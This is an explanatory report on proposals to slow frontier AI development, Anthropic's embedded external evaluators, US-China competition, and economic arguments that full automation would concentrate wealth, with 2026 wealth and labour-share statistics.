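Amodei and Altman disagree about whether the labs need an exemption, but they may have different kinds of cooperation in mind. Altman wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before giving people confidence in its safety work. He is probably right about outside evaluators, publishing safety findings and most joint research. But Amodei's second step includes limits on the rate of progress. These seem to require an exemption or a law, because no careful lawyer would let a company agree to them while it could face a billion-dollar claim.

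Critics suspect that the request is meant to protect the leading companies. The suspicion is reasonable, because an agreement to slow down could raise their profits even if AI were harmless. Suppose two labs each earn 60 billion dollars a year before research costs and each spend 40 billion on research, mostly to avoid falling behind the other. If both halve their research, neither gains on the other, and each one's profit rises from 20 to 40 billion. Customers get worse products, as they do under any cartel.

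This does not prove that the labs want a cartel. In the example, a limit that applied only to the two leaders would protect them poorly, because smaller companies could catch up. Leaders who wanted protection would ask for rules that were expensive for newcomers to meet. The terms of an exemption are therefore more informative than the motives of those requesting it. A narrow exemption would not cover discussions of prices, customers or wages, would let a small company reach the same level of capability as a large one, and would expire after a year or two. It could also require labs to spend the research money they save on safety.

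Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Romero mentions the view that the essay was marketing for the sale. Warning that a product is powerful enough to be dangerous can advertise it. But investors buy shares in a fast-growing company because they expect it to keep growing, so a promise to slow down would be a strange way to attract them. It is hard to know why Amodei wrote the essay, but the evaluators he invited in can be useful whatever his motives.

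The plaintiffs in Buist would let elected governments set the pace of AI development. Unlike a voluntary agreement, a law would bind companies that want to race, and voters could change it if it turned out too strict. But laws take time. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei argued that companies should work on standards in parallel because "AI is advancing very quickly". A government may also refuse, as Trump did, or give way to companies that spend money on elections.

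If Congress granted an exemption in exchange for supervision, the labs could propose limits quickly, and officials could reject any that looked like cartel behavior. This would still require an administration that wanted a slower pace.

### If China does not slow down

The most common objection to an American slowdown is that Chinese labs would use it to catch up. Amodei agrees that this would be bad. He wants the United States to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, protect models against theft, and stop competitors from training their own models on American models' answers without permission (distillation).

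The risk a slowdown poses to the American lead over China depends on how large that lead is and how much the labs slow. Suppose the lead is 12 months and Chinese labs continue at full speed. If American labs work at three quarters of their usual speed for two years, they make 18 months of progress in 24 and their lead shrinks to 6 months. At half speed, they lose the whole lead. A mild slowdown would therefore preserve part of a long lead, but a halt of several years would require China to halt too. Romero thinks China is too far behind for a slowdown to threaten the American position, but if he is wrong, the policy could be reckless.

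The calculation may overstate what American labs would lose by slowing down, because Chinese labs also learn from them. If some of the Chinese labs' speed comes from distilling American models and reading American research, they will slow down too when there is less to copy. The calculation may also understate the loss, because a lab can hide its most capable models and nobody outside China can measure the gap exactly.

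*The Manhattan Trap* also replies that a Chinese lab that loses control of its AI would endanger China as well. The Global Times's reaction suggests that in September China did not see the proposal as a response to a shared danger, and an American plan that combines cooperation with chip controls is easy to read as hostile. The two governments agreed that month to set up an incident hotline. It cannot limit how fast either country develops AI, but it could help each side believe the other's account of an accident.

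### What a delay would cost

A slowdown would also postpone the benefits. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If he is right about AI, people would die because of the delay.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2024) asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for growth. In one example, AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction each year. Society can stop using it at any time and keep the gains. The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, people should use AI for 40 years and accept a total risk of about one in three. If wellbeing levels off faster (a coefficient of relative risk aversion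 of 2 instead of 1), they should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4 per cent.

Jones finds that people should accept much more risk if AI also lengthens their lives, because extra years of life do not lose value the way extra goods do, such as a second car. The philosopher Nick Bostrom develops this idea in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which counts only the interests of people alive today. He compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. If people have 40 years left on average and a safe superintelligence would give them 1,400, building it raises their life expectancy as long as the risk of disaster is below 97 per cent.

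That figure compares building superintelligence with never building it. A slowdown only postpones it, so the loss is much smaller. About 170,000 people die every day, which adds up to roughly 0.75 per cent of the world's population in a year. Suppose that a safe superintelligence would save everyone still alive when it arrives, that a disaster would kill everyone, and that the risk of disaster is 20 per cent. Waiting a year then saves lives on average if it lowers the risk to below about 19.4 per cent.

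On these assumptions, someone who cares only about people now living should wait even longer than Gan's labs. Under the common rule, the labs stop waiting when another month lowers the cumulative hazard by less than 0.25 per cent, while the monthly death rate is only about 0.06 per cent. People would wait less if they value the near future more than the distant future, or if they expect AI to make life much better as well as longer. Anyone who also counts future generations should wait longer, because extinction would prevent them from ever being born.

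Bostrom's conclusion is closer to Amodei's than the comparison to surgery suggests. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best plan is to build the system quickly, then pause briefly before using it fully, when researchers can learn the most from studying it. But he warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. Both men's positions therefore depend on whether current models are close enough to the dangerous ones to make a delay worthwhile, and whether labs would use the time for safety.

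### What the labs had done by December

The first of Amodei's three steps progressed furthest. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, the organisation that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Six METR staff received company computers, office space and internal tools like those Anthropic's own risk assessors use. Anthropic's employees can speak to them much as they do to colleagues, except about customers' data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models.

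METR can publish its findings without permission. Anthropic may remove information only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified. These terms address researchers' worry, noted in CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, about labs controlling what evaluators could see and publish. Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators, and METR was the only one in the top tier. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval before publishing, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

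Amodei cites bank supervisors, who work inside large banks in a similar way, as a precedent. But a supervisor works for the state and can force a bank to change its behaviour, while METR works by invitation and its main power is to tell the public what it has seen.

A separate METR project, which began before the embedded team arrived, shows how much removals can matter. On 5 November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said this evidence could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the removals made METR's work harder to check.

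METR concluded that Anthropic was developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish said METR also found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own, but that the pace could increase further by default. Anthropic was therefore speeding up even though it had asked the industry to slow down. This is consistent with Amodei's view that one lab cannot solve the problem alone, but also with the call having had no effect. Because the labs had not agreed on a pace, the finding may have given rivals a reason to hurry.

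In November Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which relied on law rather than agreement for much of his plan. He proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier in general. He still considered a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable. He wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following the principles voluntarily and hoped to formalise them over time.

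He also defends what he calls a race to the top, in which a careful lab shows that good practice is possible and others copy it. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then usually take more interest in it. He admits that this works best for a lab in the lead, and that taking the lead speeds everyone up. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's best practice is still far from good enough, so its example isn't worth the extra speed. He adds that a lab could set the same example from second place.

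## The argument that full automation concentrates wealth

A slowdown would postpone the gains from AI without changing who owns them. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that ownership would matter far more than it does today if machines could do all the work. They predict that nearly everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest when that happened, or to their heirs, unless governments taxed capital heavily worldwide.

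Their argument has five steps:

1. Machines become a good substitute for human work in producing whatever people want to buy.
2. Owners can then keep adding machines without running out of profitable uses for them, so nearly all income goes to capital.
3. A small part of the population owns most of the capital from the start.
4. Some owners save more than others or earn higher returns, generation after generation.
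5. Nothing interrupts the process, such as a war, a spendthrift heir or a large tax.

The essay does not predict when the first step will happen. "Full automation" here means only that machines are plentiful and that every product has a machine-made version or a close substitute, so some people may still work.

### Why capital used to raise wages

In *Capital in the Twenty-first Century* (2013), the French economist Thomas Piketty claimed that inequality tends to grow without limit until a shock or redistribution interrupts it. The rich save a larger part of their income than the poor and earn higher returns, so their fortunes grow faster. Trammell and Patel accept both observations but think Piketty was wrong about the past, because capital needed workers. Extra hammers are of little use without more carpenters, so as the rich accumulated hammers, each hammer earned less and each carpenter's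 time became more valuable.

The strength of this correction depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. If labour becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to capital, firms use σ per cent more capital per worker. A standard formula for output Y, with capital K and labour L, is

Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

and a is the weight of capital in production. If competing firms pay for each input what its last unit adds to output, then

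capital income ÷ labour income = a/(1 − a) × (K/L)^ρ.

If labour receives two thirds of income, the ratio of capital income to labour income is 0.5. If capital per worker then rises a hundredfold and nothing else changes, the new ratio depends on σ. If σ is 2, then ρ is 0.5 and the ratio rises by a factor of 100^0.5, or 10, to 5, which leaves labour with a sixth of income, about 17 per cent. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and the ratio falls by a factor of 100, to 0.005, which leaves labour with 99.5 per cent. If σ is 1, then ρ is 0 and the ratio does not change.

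Firms will use a hundred times as much capital per worker only if capital becomes cheaper relative to labour. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5, capital's relative price has to fall by a factor of 10,000. At an elasticity of 1 it has to fall by a factor of 100, and at 2 by a factor of only 10. Owners have a hundred times as much capital per worker to rent out, so their income rises relative to workers' income only if the relative price falls by a factor of less than 100, which requires an elasticity above 1.

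| Elasticity | Labour share after a hundredfold rise in capital | Pay per worker | Total income of owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.5% | 2.2 times as high | 98% lower |
| 1 | 66.7% | 4.6 times as high | 4.6 times as high |
| 2 | 16.7% | 4 times as high | 40 times as high |
| Infinite | 2.0% | Unchanged | 100 times as high |

Capital per worker has grown enormously since the Industrial Revolution, but labour's share has never been close to 99.5 per cent. Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026) gives the textbook explanation that the elasticity is about 1. Trammell and Patel think the elasticity is lower and that inventions have kept labour's share steady by making workers more productive. If workers have a hundred times as much capital but technology also makes them a hundred times as productive, the ratio of capital to effective labour does not change.

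A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies found that capital does not easily replace labour in the American economy. Piketty's evidence for a high elasticity of substitution between the two was that capital relative to output and capital's share of income both fell in Britain and France in the middle of the twentieth century. With a low elasticity, capital's share should have risen. But both countries regulated capital unusually heavily at the time. A later study found that the pattern reverses after excluding housing and correctly accounting for depreciation and changes in prices.

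All these estimates come from machines that needed people to build and run them. They are good evidence against Piketty's account of the past, but provide little evidence about machines that do not need people. Trammell and Patel have no measurement of the future elasticity either, and infer that it will be above 1 from the definition of full automation.

### Can the labour share fall to zero?

The economist Brian Albrecht finds it plausible that AI will raise the capital share but doubts that the share will reach 100 per cent. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he points out that people build machines only while the return covers depreciation and compensates savers for waiting.

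The economy with an elasticity of 2 illustrates this. Suppose capital earns 12 per cent a year at first, 5 per cent of it wears out each year, and savers want a further 3 per cent a year for putting off consumption. They keep investing until the return falls to 8 per cent, which just covers both. By then capital per worker has grown fourfold and the labour share has fallen from 67 to 50 per cent, where it stays. If capital grew without limit, the return would fall towards a minimum of 4 per cent, because these machines can produce something without any workers. But savers stop investing before then because they need 8 per cent. The capital share would approach 100 per cent only if the minimum return were above 8 per cent.

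Albrecht adds that rapid progress raises the return investors require, because it makes last year's machines obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30 per cent of its value each year, an investor who wants 3 per cent a year for waiting must earn 33 per cent a year before depreciation, indefinitely.

This second point is weaker than it looks. A chip becomes obsolete because next year's chip does more for the same money. The amount that a dollar's worth of new machines can produce without workers therefore rises every year, and if progress continues it will eventually clear a hurdle of 33 per cent too. If progress stops, so does the obsolescence. (The value of that output could still fall if people grew tired of what machines make.)

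Albrecht's first point is more important for the coming decades. The labour share could fall to 40 or 30 per cent and stop, which would transform the distribution of income but leave wages worth taxing and skills worth learning. Trammell and Patel hardly discuss that outcome. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, objects that asking how easily capital replaces labour makes no sense once it has done so. He is right about a fully automated economy, but Albrecht is mostly writing about the transition to one.

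Income might also go to the owners of something other than machines. *Digital Abundance Meets Scarce Architects* (2025) adds a third input that both capital and labour need and whose supply is hard to increase. As that input becomes relatively scarce, it limits production and its owners receive a growing share of national income. Land and energy are obvious candidates. Trammell and Patel reply that natural resources account for only about 5 per cent of the world's income now, and they don't expect that to change for a long time. Either way, labour's share falls, and how concentrated wealth becomes depends on who owns the scarce input.

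### Will people still pay for people?

The elasticity also depends on customers' tastes. If people insist on having their hair cut by a human, capital can't replace hairdressers, however good the robots are.

The technology analyst Ben Thompson predicts in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* that people will keep wanting things from other people, including art, companionship and podcasts. Agriculture employed 81 per cent of Americans in 1810 and employs about 1 per cent now, and workers moved into jobs that nobody in 1810 could have imagined. Thompson also accuses Trammell and Patel of a one-sided view of human nature. If they assume that people who have everything will still envy the rich, he argues, they should also assume that people will still value each other's work.

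There is a little experimental support for this. Alex Imas, who leads research on the economics of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, described an experiment in a conversation with Trammell that Patel published in June 2026. Imas and his colleagues asked people to bid real money for an art print. People bid much more when they believed that a person, rather than an AI, had made it. When they were told that 500 copies existed, the premium for the human-made print shrank, while bids for the AI print did not change. Imas thinks bidders were paying for a connection to the artist. The experiment tested only art, so it does not show how much people would pay for human work in other fields, such as accounting.

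He also argues that ballerinas are a misleading example, because many jobs combine tasks that machines could do with a task that customers want a person to do. A doctor might leave all the paperwork and most of the diagnosis to AI and still earn a good living by telling patients what is wrong with them.

Trammell replies by imagining an economist in medieval Mongolia who sees that some things, such as singing, need a person, while others, such as transport by horse, do not. The economist might predict that as people grew rich, they would have enough horses, yoghurt and tents and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented thousands of other things to buy, and singers still get a negligible share of spending. Trammell expects the same to happen again, though he says it could go either way.

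Computing is an example of the opposite. The number of transistors in the world has grown at least a trillionfold, yet according to Patel the share of the economy spent on computing has been falling, because the value of each calculation fell even faster. AI may have changed this. Patel says that the H100, an AI chip, cost more to rent in 2026 than three years earlier, even though much better chips had come out since. If people keep finding valuable new uses for computing, its share will rise.

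Even if most people want human services, their preferences may have little effect on the share of income that goes to labour if they have little of the money. Suppose a billionaire reinvests 90 per cent of his income in automated factories and spends half of the rest on human services, so that only 5 per cent of his income becomes wages. If people like him came to receive nearly all income, the labour share would approach 5 per cent whatever everyone else preferred. Today his investments would also create jobs, because people build the factories, but under full automation machines would build them.

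### Inequality without poverty

A falling labour share doesn't necessarily make workers poorer. At an elasticity of 2, their pay still rises fourfold. Trammell and Patel say in a note that wages may be very high even under full automation. Their essay is therefore about inequality, though readers often think it is about poverty.

Albrecht writes that labour would become worthless if machines were perfect substitutes for it. In the formula, however, pay would stay the same, and the labour share would fall only because everything else had grown. Workers could still become poorer if demand from machines raised the price of something they need that is in fixed supply, such as the land that grows their food. People who cannot work, or whose particular skill suddenly loses its value, are at risk in any case.

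*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) distinguishes two dangers. In one, people with few savings lose their jobs and cannot support themselves. In the other, many well-paid jobs remain, but a rising share of income going to capital greatly increases inequality.

A rich enough economy could easily afford to remedy the first danger. At an elasticity of 2, output in the example grows to 16 times its starting level, so paying everyone the original average income would take about 6 per cent of it. The dangerous case is when AI replaces many workers but is only slightly cheaper than they were, which leaves little new wealth to share. Imas mentions American telephone operators, whose jobs disappeared gradually between 1920 and 1940 and who mostly found other work at lower pay. Trammell thinks this could happen again, but only in a narrow range of cases, because a technology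 that can replace so many people would probably also make the economy grow fast.

Whether the second danger matters depends partly on values. Mowshowitz would happily accept a thousand times his present wealth, and an end to ageing, in a world where other people owned galaxies. Patel would not call such a distribution justified even if everybody had the equivalent of $10 million a year. Mowshowitz thinks the best reason to worry about extreme inequality is that wealth becomes political power.

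### Why some fortunes would outgrow others

A high capital share does not by itself make inequality grow forever. Trammell and Patel expect that if everyone saved the same fraction of their income and earned the same return, income inequality would settle at a very high level. They suggest a Gini coefficient of about 0.95, where 0 means everyone has the same income and 1 means one person has all of it. The highest figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

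Unequal returns would concentrate wealth further. At 7 per cent a year, a million dollars becomes about 29 million in 50 years, while at 4 per cent it becomes about 7 million. If two families started with equal wealth and earned these different returns, one would be about four times as rich as the other after 50 years and about seventeen times as rich after a century.

Large investors have long had an advantage over smaller ones. Piketty found that between 1980 and 2010 the largest American university endowments earned higher returns than the smaller ones. He attributed this to better managers and a wider choice of investments. Researching a company costs the same whether one invests a thousand dollars or a billion, so it is worthwhile only for the larger investment.

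Trammell and Patel think AI may widen the gap because many of the most valuable AI companies are private, and ordinary savers cannot easily buy shares in them. Private firms held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent today. One likely cause is that more of a company's value now lies in ideas and software, which outsiders find hard to assess and the company does not want to reveal. Listing on a stock exchange also becomes less attractive as wealth concentrates, because the small savers a company could reach by listing have less to invest.

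This is one of the weaker parts of the argument, as Trammell has partly conceded. In June he pointed out that publicly traded companies still accounted for more than 80 per cent of the value of all American companies except the smallest, and that OpenAI and Anthropic seemed likely to go public soon. He guessed that buying a small share of the whole economy would keep getting easier. If so, the gap between 7 and 4 per cent would narrow.

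Differences in saving rates would still widen gaps in wealth. Today a saver's advantage shrinks as capital accumulates, because returns fall and other people's wages rise. Under full automation, returns would fall less and wages would rise less. The fortune of a family that spent almost nothing could grow faster than a more generous family's indefinitely, as long as the family took enough risk to keep up without going bankrupt.

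### Inheritance and the end of catching up

In each generation, wages let young people with no capital save and retire with some, and the heir to a lost fortune can find a job. If almost all income came from capital, a person's place in the wealth distribution would depend mainly on how much the parents had, how many children they had, and how much they passed on. A family that spent its fortune would have almost no way to regain its place, though it might still live comfortably.

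Great fortunes have often shrunk because heirs spent them or invested them badly. Patel adds that a century ago even a prudent heir had no simple way to invest in the whole economy, and that he would probably have missed the few companies that produced most of the growth. Trusts can already stop heirs from spending the money, and AI managers might follow a founder's instructions for centuries. New entrepreneurs also dilute old wealth today, because someone with a good idea can grow rich on other people's money, but that would stop if the entrepreneurs were AI systems that somebody owned.

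The same reasoning applies to countries. For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because they had plenty of workers whom modern equipment made much more productive. Under full automation, investors would no longer need workers, so they would have no special reason to build factories where workers are plentiful. If one country then has ten times as much capital per person as another and both earn the same return, its income per person stays about ten times as high.

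Natural resources would help some poor countries, but probably not many. They account for a small part of the world's income and often belong to foreigners, who own about half of South Africa's. Trammell advises poor countries to start buying shares in the companies that will gain from AI, through a national fund or by subsidising their citizens' purchases. Imas is more hopeful about what poor countries could do with AI themselves. If freely available models stay only six to nine months behind the best ones, these countries could use them to skip a stage of development, as many Nigerians did when they went straight to mobile banking.

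### A worldwide tax on capital

Trammell and Patel propose the same remedy as Piketty, a steep tax on capital whose rate rises with a person's wealth. They admit that the tax would do more economic harm than it would today, because when growth comes from accumulating machines, discouraging saving lowers the growth rate itself. If the tax reduced annual growth from 10 to 9 per cent, the economy after 50 years would be 37 per cent smaller than without the tax, though still 74 times its original size.

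The tax would have to cover the whole world because investors can move their capital. When one of two countries raises its tax, investors can leave their old machines there and put all new ones in the other. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, the low-tax country would have twice as much of their capital as the high-tax one after roughly a decade, and at 100 per cent this would take less than a year. Factories without workers can also be built almost anywhere, and a tax haven that attracted enough of them might outgrow all the countries trying to punish it.

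Albrecht objects that workers would end up paying the tax. If savers insist on a 3 per cent return after tax, they will invest in fewer machines until the return before tax rises enough to give them 3 per cent again. Agreement between governments does not prevent this, because people can escape the tax by spending their money instead of investing it.

In the example with an elasticity of 2, where capital stops growing at four times its starting level, a 25 per cent tax on the return after depreciation means that savers need a return of 4 per cent before tax. Capital per worker then settles about a third lower, and wages 10 per cent lower. If the government gives all the revenue to workers, they get back about 8 of those 10 percentage points, which leaves them slightly worse off than they would have been without the tax.

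The result changes when labour earns very little. Suppose wages are 1 per cent of national income and capital earns the other 99. A tax that raised 2 per cent of national income for workers would leave them better off even if their wages fell to zero. Albrecht's objection, which is strong when workers receive half of all income, is therefore weak in the world that Trammell and Patel describe.

It also assumes that savers stop investing as soon as the return falls below a fixed level. Patel thinks some of the richest people accumulate wealth for its own sake and would do so almost regardless of the return. These people would come to own everything, and a tax would change their behaviour least, though it would still leave them with less to invest.

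Albrecht's aim also differs from Trammell and Patel's. He asks whether the tax raises workers' living standards, while they mainly want to limit the gap between rich and poor. A tax could narrow that gap without raising workers' living standards.

Several economists prefer to tax consumption. A flat consumption tax, paid out in equal sums to everyone, need not discourage saving, since it takes the same fraction whether people spend now or later. Trammell and Patel accept this in a later addition to their essay, but note that ownership would keep concentrating even if living standards did not grow more unequal. They also favor taxes on large inheritances. Around half of what people leave behind is money they had meant to spend while alive, so taxing it should discourage saving less than taxing the living would. Mowshowitz replies that the rich would probably no longer die in the world they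 describe.

### Would people still own the machines?

Mowshowitz agrees that the conclusion follows from the premises, but thinks the essay also assumes, without saying so, that people survive, that they control AI systems far more capable than themselves, that they still own most of the capital, and that the law protects property of unlimited size. He considers these assumptions much more doubtful than any about elasticities. Thompson similarly finds it odd that such capable machines would still obey human owners under the property law of 2025, and thinks that if the machines did bring abundance, people's ideas about property would change a great deal.

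The essay's own reasoning about compound growth supports part of this objection. If AI systems could own property, they would be patient investors with excellent information and few expenses. A group of them that began with 1 per cent of all wealth and earned 10 per cent a year, while people earned 5 per cent, would own half of all wealth in about a century. A government could forbid AIs to own anything, but Mowshowitz expects this would make it hard for them to do business.

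The prediction also depends on an unusual government, strong enough to protect a fortune the size of a galaxy but unwilling to tax it. Mowshowitz expects that voters would redistribute a great deal if they stayed in charge. If voters lost control, whoever took over would decide what happened to the property, and legal ownership would mean little. Extreme private inequality could still last if the owners controlled the state. Trammell and Patel think it should be possible to keep democratic control when nobody needs human labour, though it won't happen by default.

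None of this refutes the economic argument, which is conditional, but it does limit how far anyone should rely on it as a forecast. Anyone who expects AI to stay under human control should take the concentration of ownership seriously, though losing control of AI is a more urgent problem for those who don't expect that.

### Signs that machines can reproduce themselves

The essay's first two steps would be visible in economic statistics. In particular, machines would begin to build more machines with hardly any human work at any stage. An automated factory alone does not show this, because people may still have made its parts.

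Economists can check this by following a product down its supply chain. If a robot sells for 100 dollars, the company that assembles it might spend 60 on parts, pay 10 in wages and keep 30 for its owners. Capital then receives three quarters of the value the company adds. But if the parts maker pays 30 in wages and keeps 30, workers across the chain receive 40 of the 100 dollars and capital receives 60. This 60 per cent is called the network-adjusted capital share. At 100 per cent, no one along the chain earns a wage, and the industry could expand without hiring anyone.

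In June, Trammell put this share at about 50 per cent, and stable, for computers and electronics in the United States. In July, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, a set of twelve indicators he works on, showed it flat or slightly falling. The highest share in any American industry was also flat, and lower than it had been earlier in the century. Growth in output and productivity looked normal. Real interest rates, which should rise if people expect explosive growth, were somewhat high.

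Two of the twelve indicators, the capital share of national income and the share of software and research in business assets, gave what the lab calls strong evidence of a transformation. But both had already been rising for a long time. The lab compares recent figures with a range centred on the 2010 level, so a trend that began well before modern AI can count as strong evidence even if it has not sped up. The lab itself saw "no decisive evidence" of a transformation.

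A falling labour share is a poor test of whether machines can reproduce themselves, though Haver Analytics treats it as the surest sign that companies are adopting AI agents. The labour share can fall for other reasons, and Imas mentions research that finds no long-run American decline once the accounting rules are held constant. It could also rise while machines reproduced themselves, if a fully automated industry made its products so cheap that people spent less on them in total and more on doctors and singers.

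For that reason Imas wants economists to measure how much more customers will pay to keep a person involved in each kind of work, and how quickly they tire of machine-made goods as these become cheaper. He says hardly any such data exist. Without them, economists could not tell how much of the world's income was about to move from workers to owners, even if the network-adjusted capital share in electronics were 100 per cent.

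## Who owns the gains so far

Full automation is still a forecast, but AI has already made some people very rich. By late 2026, wealth rankings, official statistics and payroll records gave a partial picture of who had gained.

### The largest fortunes

In *Billionaire Census 2026*, a report by the data company Altrata, Imberg and Shaban (2026) counted 29 people with more than $50 billion each in 2025. Together they held $4.1 trillion, or 27.2 per cent of all billionaire wealth. In 2017, only ten people had more than $50 billion each, and together they held 7.2 per cent of all billionaire wealth.

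Much of this increase comes from the size of the group. The line stays at $50 billion while prices and markets rise, so more people cross it. Each member held an average of 0.72 per cent of billionaire wealth in 2017 and 0.94 per cent in 2025, which is a much smaller change. (The ten richest alone did at least as well as the second average, since the 29 include people only just over the line.)

The 27.2 per cent also covers only billionaires, so it would stay the same if everyone else lost half their wealth. Billionaires as a group have not become richer relative to other very rich people. Since the mid-2010s they have held 23 to 25 per cent of the wealth of everyone with more than $30 million.

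Another ranking, by the research group Hurun, links 114 of the world's 4,020 billionaires to AI companies, and 46 of the 114 are new to the list, according to Mint (2026). The 114 make up less than 3 per cent of all billionaires, but their number doesn't show how much wealth they hold, because their fortunes vary widely. The three 22-year-old founders of Mercor, a recruitment company, have $2.4 billion each, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia has $172 billion.

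AI has also shrunk some fortunes. The wealth of the two founders of the software company Atlassian halved, and Marc Benioff of Salesforce lost a third of his, as AI threatened the products they sell. Hurun's chairman thinks every dollar of new AI wealth broadly matches a dollar of disruption elsewhere in technology. That sounds too neat, but some of the new wealth is probably a transfer from one group of owners to another.

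Imberg and Shaban consider AI a major cause of the recent gains. Among the 150 listed companies that contribute most to billionaire wealth, they compared those that had invested at least $30 million in AI with the rest. The market value of the companies that had invested grew 23 per cent faster over 2024 and 2025. But $30 million is a small sum for companies of this size, and a company that is already doing well can more easily afford it. Gioino (2026), in *There are fewer than 4,000 billionaires worldwide*, reports that Shaban himself cautioned against treating the 23 per cent figure as precise.

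Most of these fortunes are shares, so they can disappear quickly. Hurun valued the holdings of Anthropic's seven founders at $3.7 billion each, about 1 per cent of a company then worth $380 billion. If the next investors paid half as much per share, each founder would lose $1.85 billion on paper. Elon Musk became the first trillionaire when SpaceX, which owns his AI company, listed on the stock market in mid-2026. By August, Altrata was calling that status temporary.

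### The top 1 per cent in the United States

The Federal Reserve publishes quarterly figures on the wealth of all U.S. households, which show how the rich have done compared with everyone else. *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (Beren, 2026) gives the latest shares, and *As the 1 percent get richer* (Duren, 2026) gives figures for 1989, when the series began. The two middle entries for 1989 are calculated by subtraction.

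| Households, by wealth | Share of household wealth, Q3 1989 (per cent) | Q2 2026 (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 1 per cent | 22.8 | 32.5 |
| Next 9 per cent | 38.0 | 36.4 |
| Next 40 per cent | 35.7 | 28.8 |
| Bottom half | 3.5 | 2.3 |

The top 1 per cent's share is the highest in the series. Most of the increase came out of the share held by households between the middle and the top tenth, which started with more than the bottom half. The bottom half's share is smaller than in 1989, but its wealth has grown in dollars. Fakti.bg's *Wealth boom meets price shock in US*, citing Reuters, reports that the bottom half's wealth rose by about 10 per cent, before inflation, between the end of Joe Biden's presidency and the second quarter of 2026, while total household wealth rose by 16.5 per cent.

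AI cannot explain most of the long rise in the top 1 per cent's share of wealth. According to FRED's *Share of Net Worth Held by the Top 1%*, the share was already 30.8 per cent in the third quarter of 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT appeared. More than four fifths of the increase since 1989 had happened by then.

AI may well have contributed to the rise since 2024 in the top 1 per cent's share of wealth, because investors' enthusiasm for it has pushed up share prices. The group owns about $33 trillion of stocks and mutual funds, or 51 per cent of the household total. If share prices fell by 30 per cent and nothing else changed, its share of all wealth would drop from 32.5 to about 30.3 per cent, slightly below its level in late 2024. The economist Emmanuel Saez also sees the stock market boom as the main cause of the recent rise, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Surging stock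 market, Trump policies boost wealth for top 1%*. Thomas Piketty told the same reporters that concentration of wealth is "all due to policies", and that politics can reverse it quickly.

The Federal Reserve's figures cannot show who owns the AI shares. They rely on a household survey conducted every three years. The Federal Reserve estimates the quarters in between and projects forward from the latest survey, according to its *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview*. The economist Eric Zwick says in Osmonbekov's *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich* (2026) that the method assumes every group holds the same mix of stocks. If the richest households hold more Nvidia shares than the method assumes, the official figures understate their gains. Zwick also suspects that the growing gap within the top 1 per cent reflects current economic shocks more than a deep change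 in the economy.

### Workers' share of income

Wages and benefits made up 53.0 per cent of the output of American businesses outside farming in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since records began in 1947. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports the figure, which comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The share was 63.9 per cent at the start of 2000, according to Popular Information's *a new low for american workers* (2026). Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports a lower share because it divides wages and benefits by the whole economy's income.

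Small changes from one quarter to the next mean little. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) first put the second quarter at 52.8 per cent, and it must have raised that estimate later if 53.0 per cent was a record low.

Most of this fall also came too early for AI to be the cause. The yearly changes in FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* imply that the labour share was about 54.5 per cent in the third quarter of 2024, so about nine of the eleven points lost since 2000 were lost by then. Gulf Daily News mentions weaker unions and globalisation among the older causes.

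Inflation may explain much of the latest drop in the labour share, which is the labour cost of a unit of output divided by the unit's price. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, that cost rose by 2.4 per cent and the labour share fell by 1.6 per cent, so prices must have risen by about 4 per cent. Tariffs and energy costs were pushing prices up, and pay often lags when prices jump. Productivity grew by 2.1 per cent over the year, about the same as the average since 2019. It should have grown faster if AI were letting companies produce much more with the same staff.

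### Who owns the AI companies

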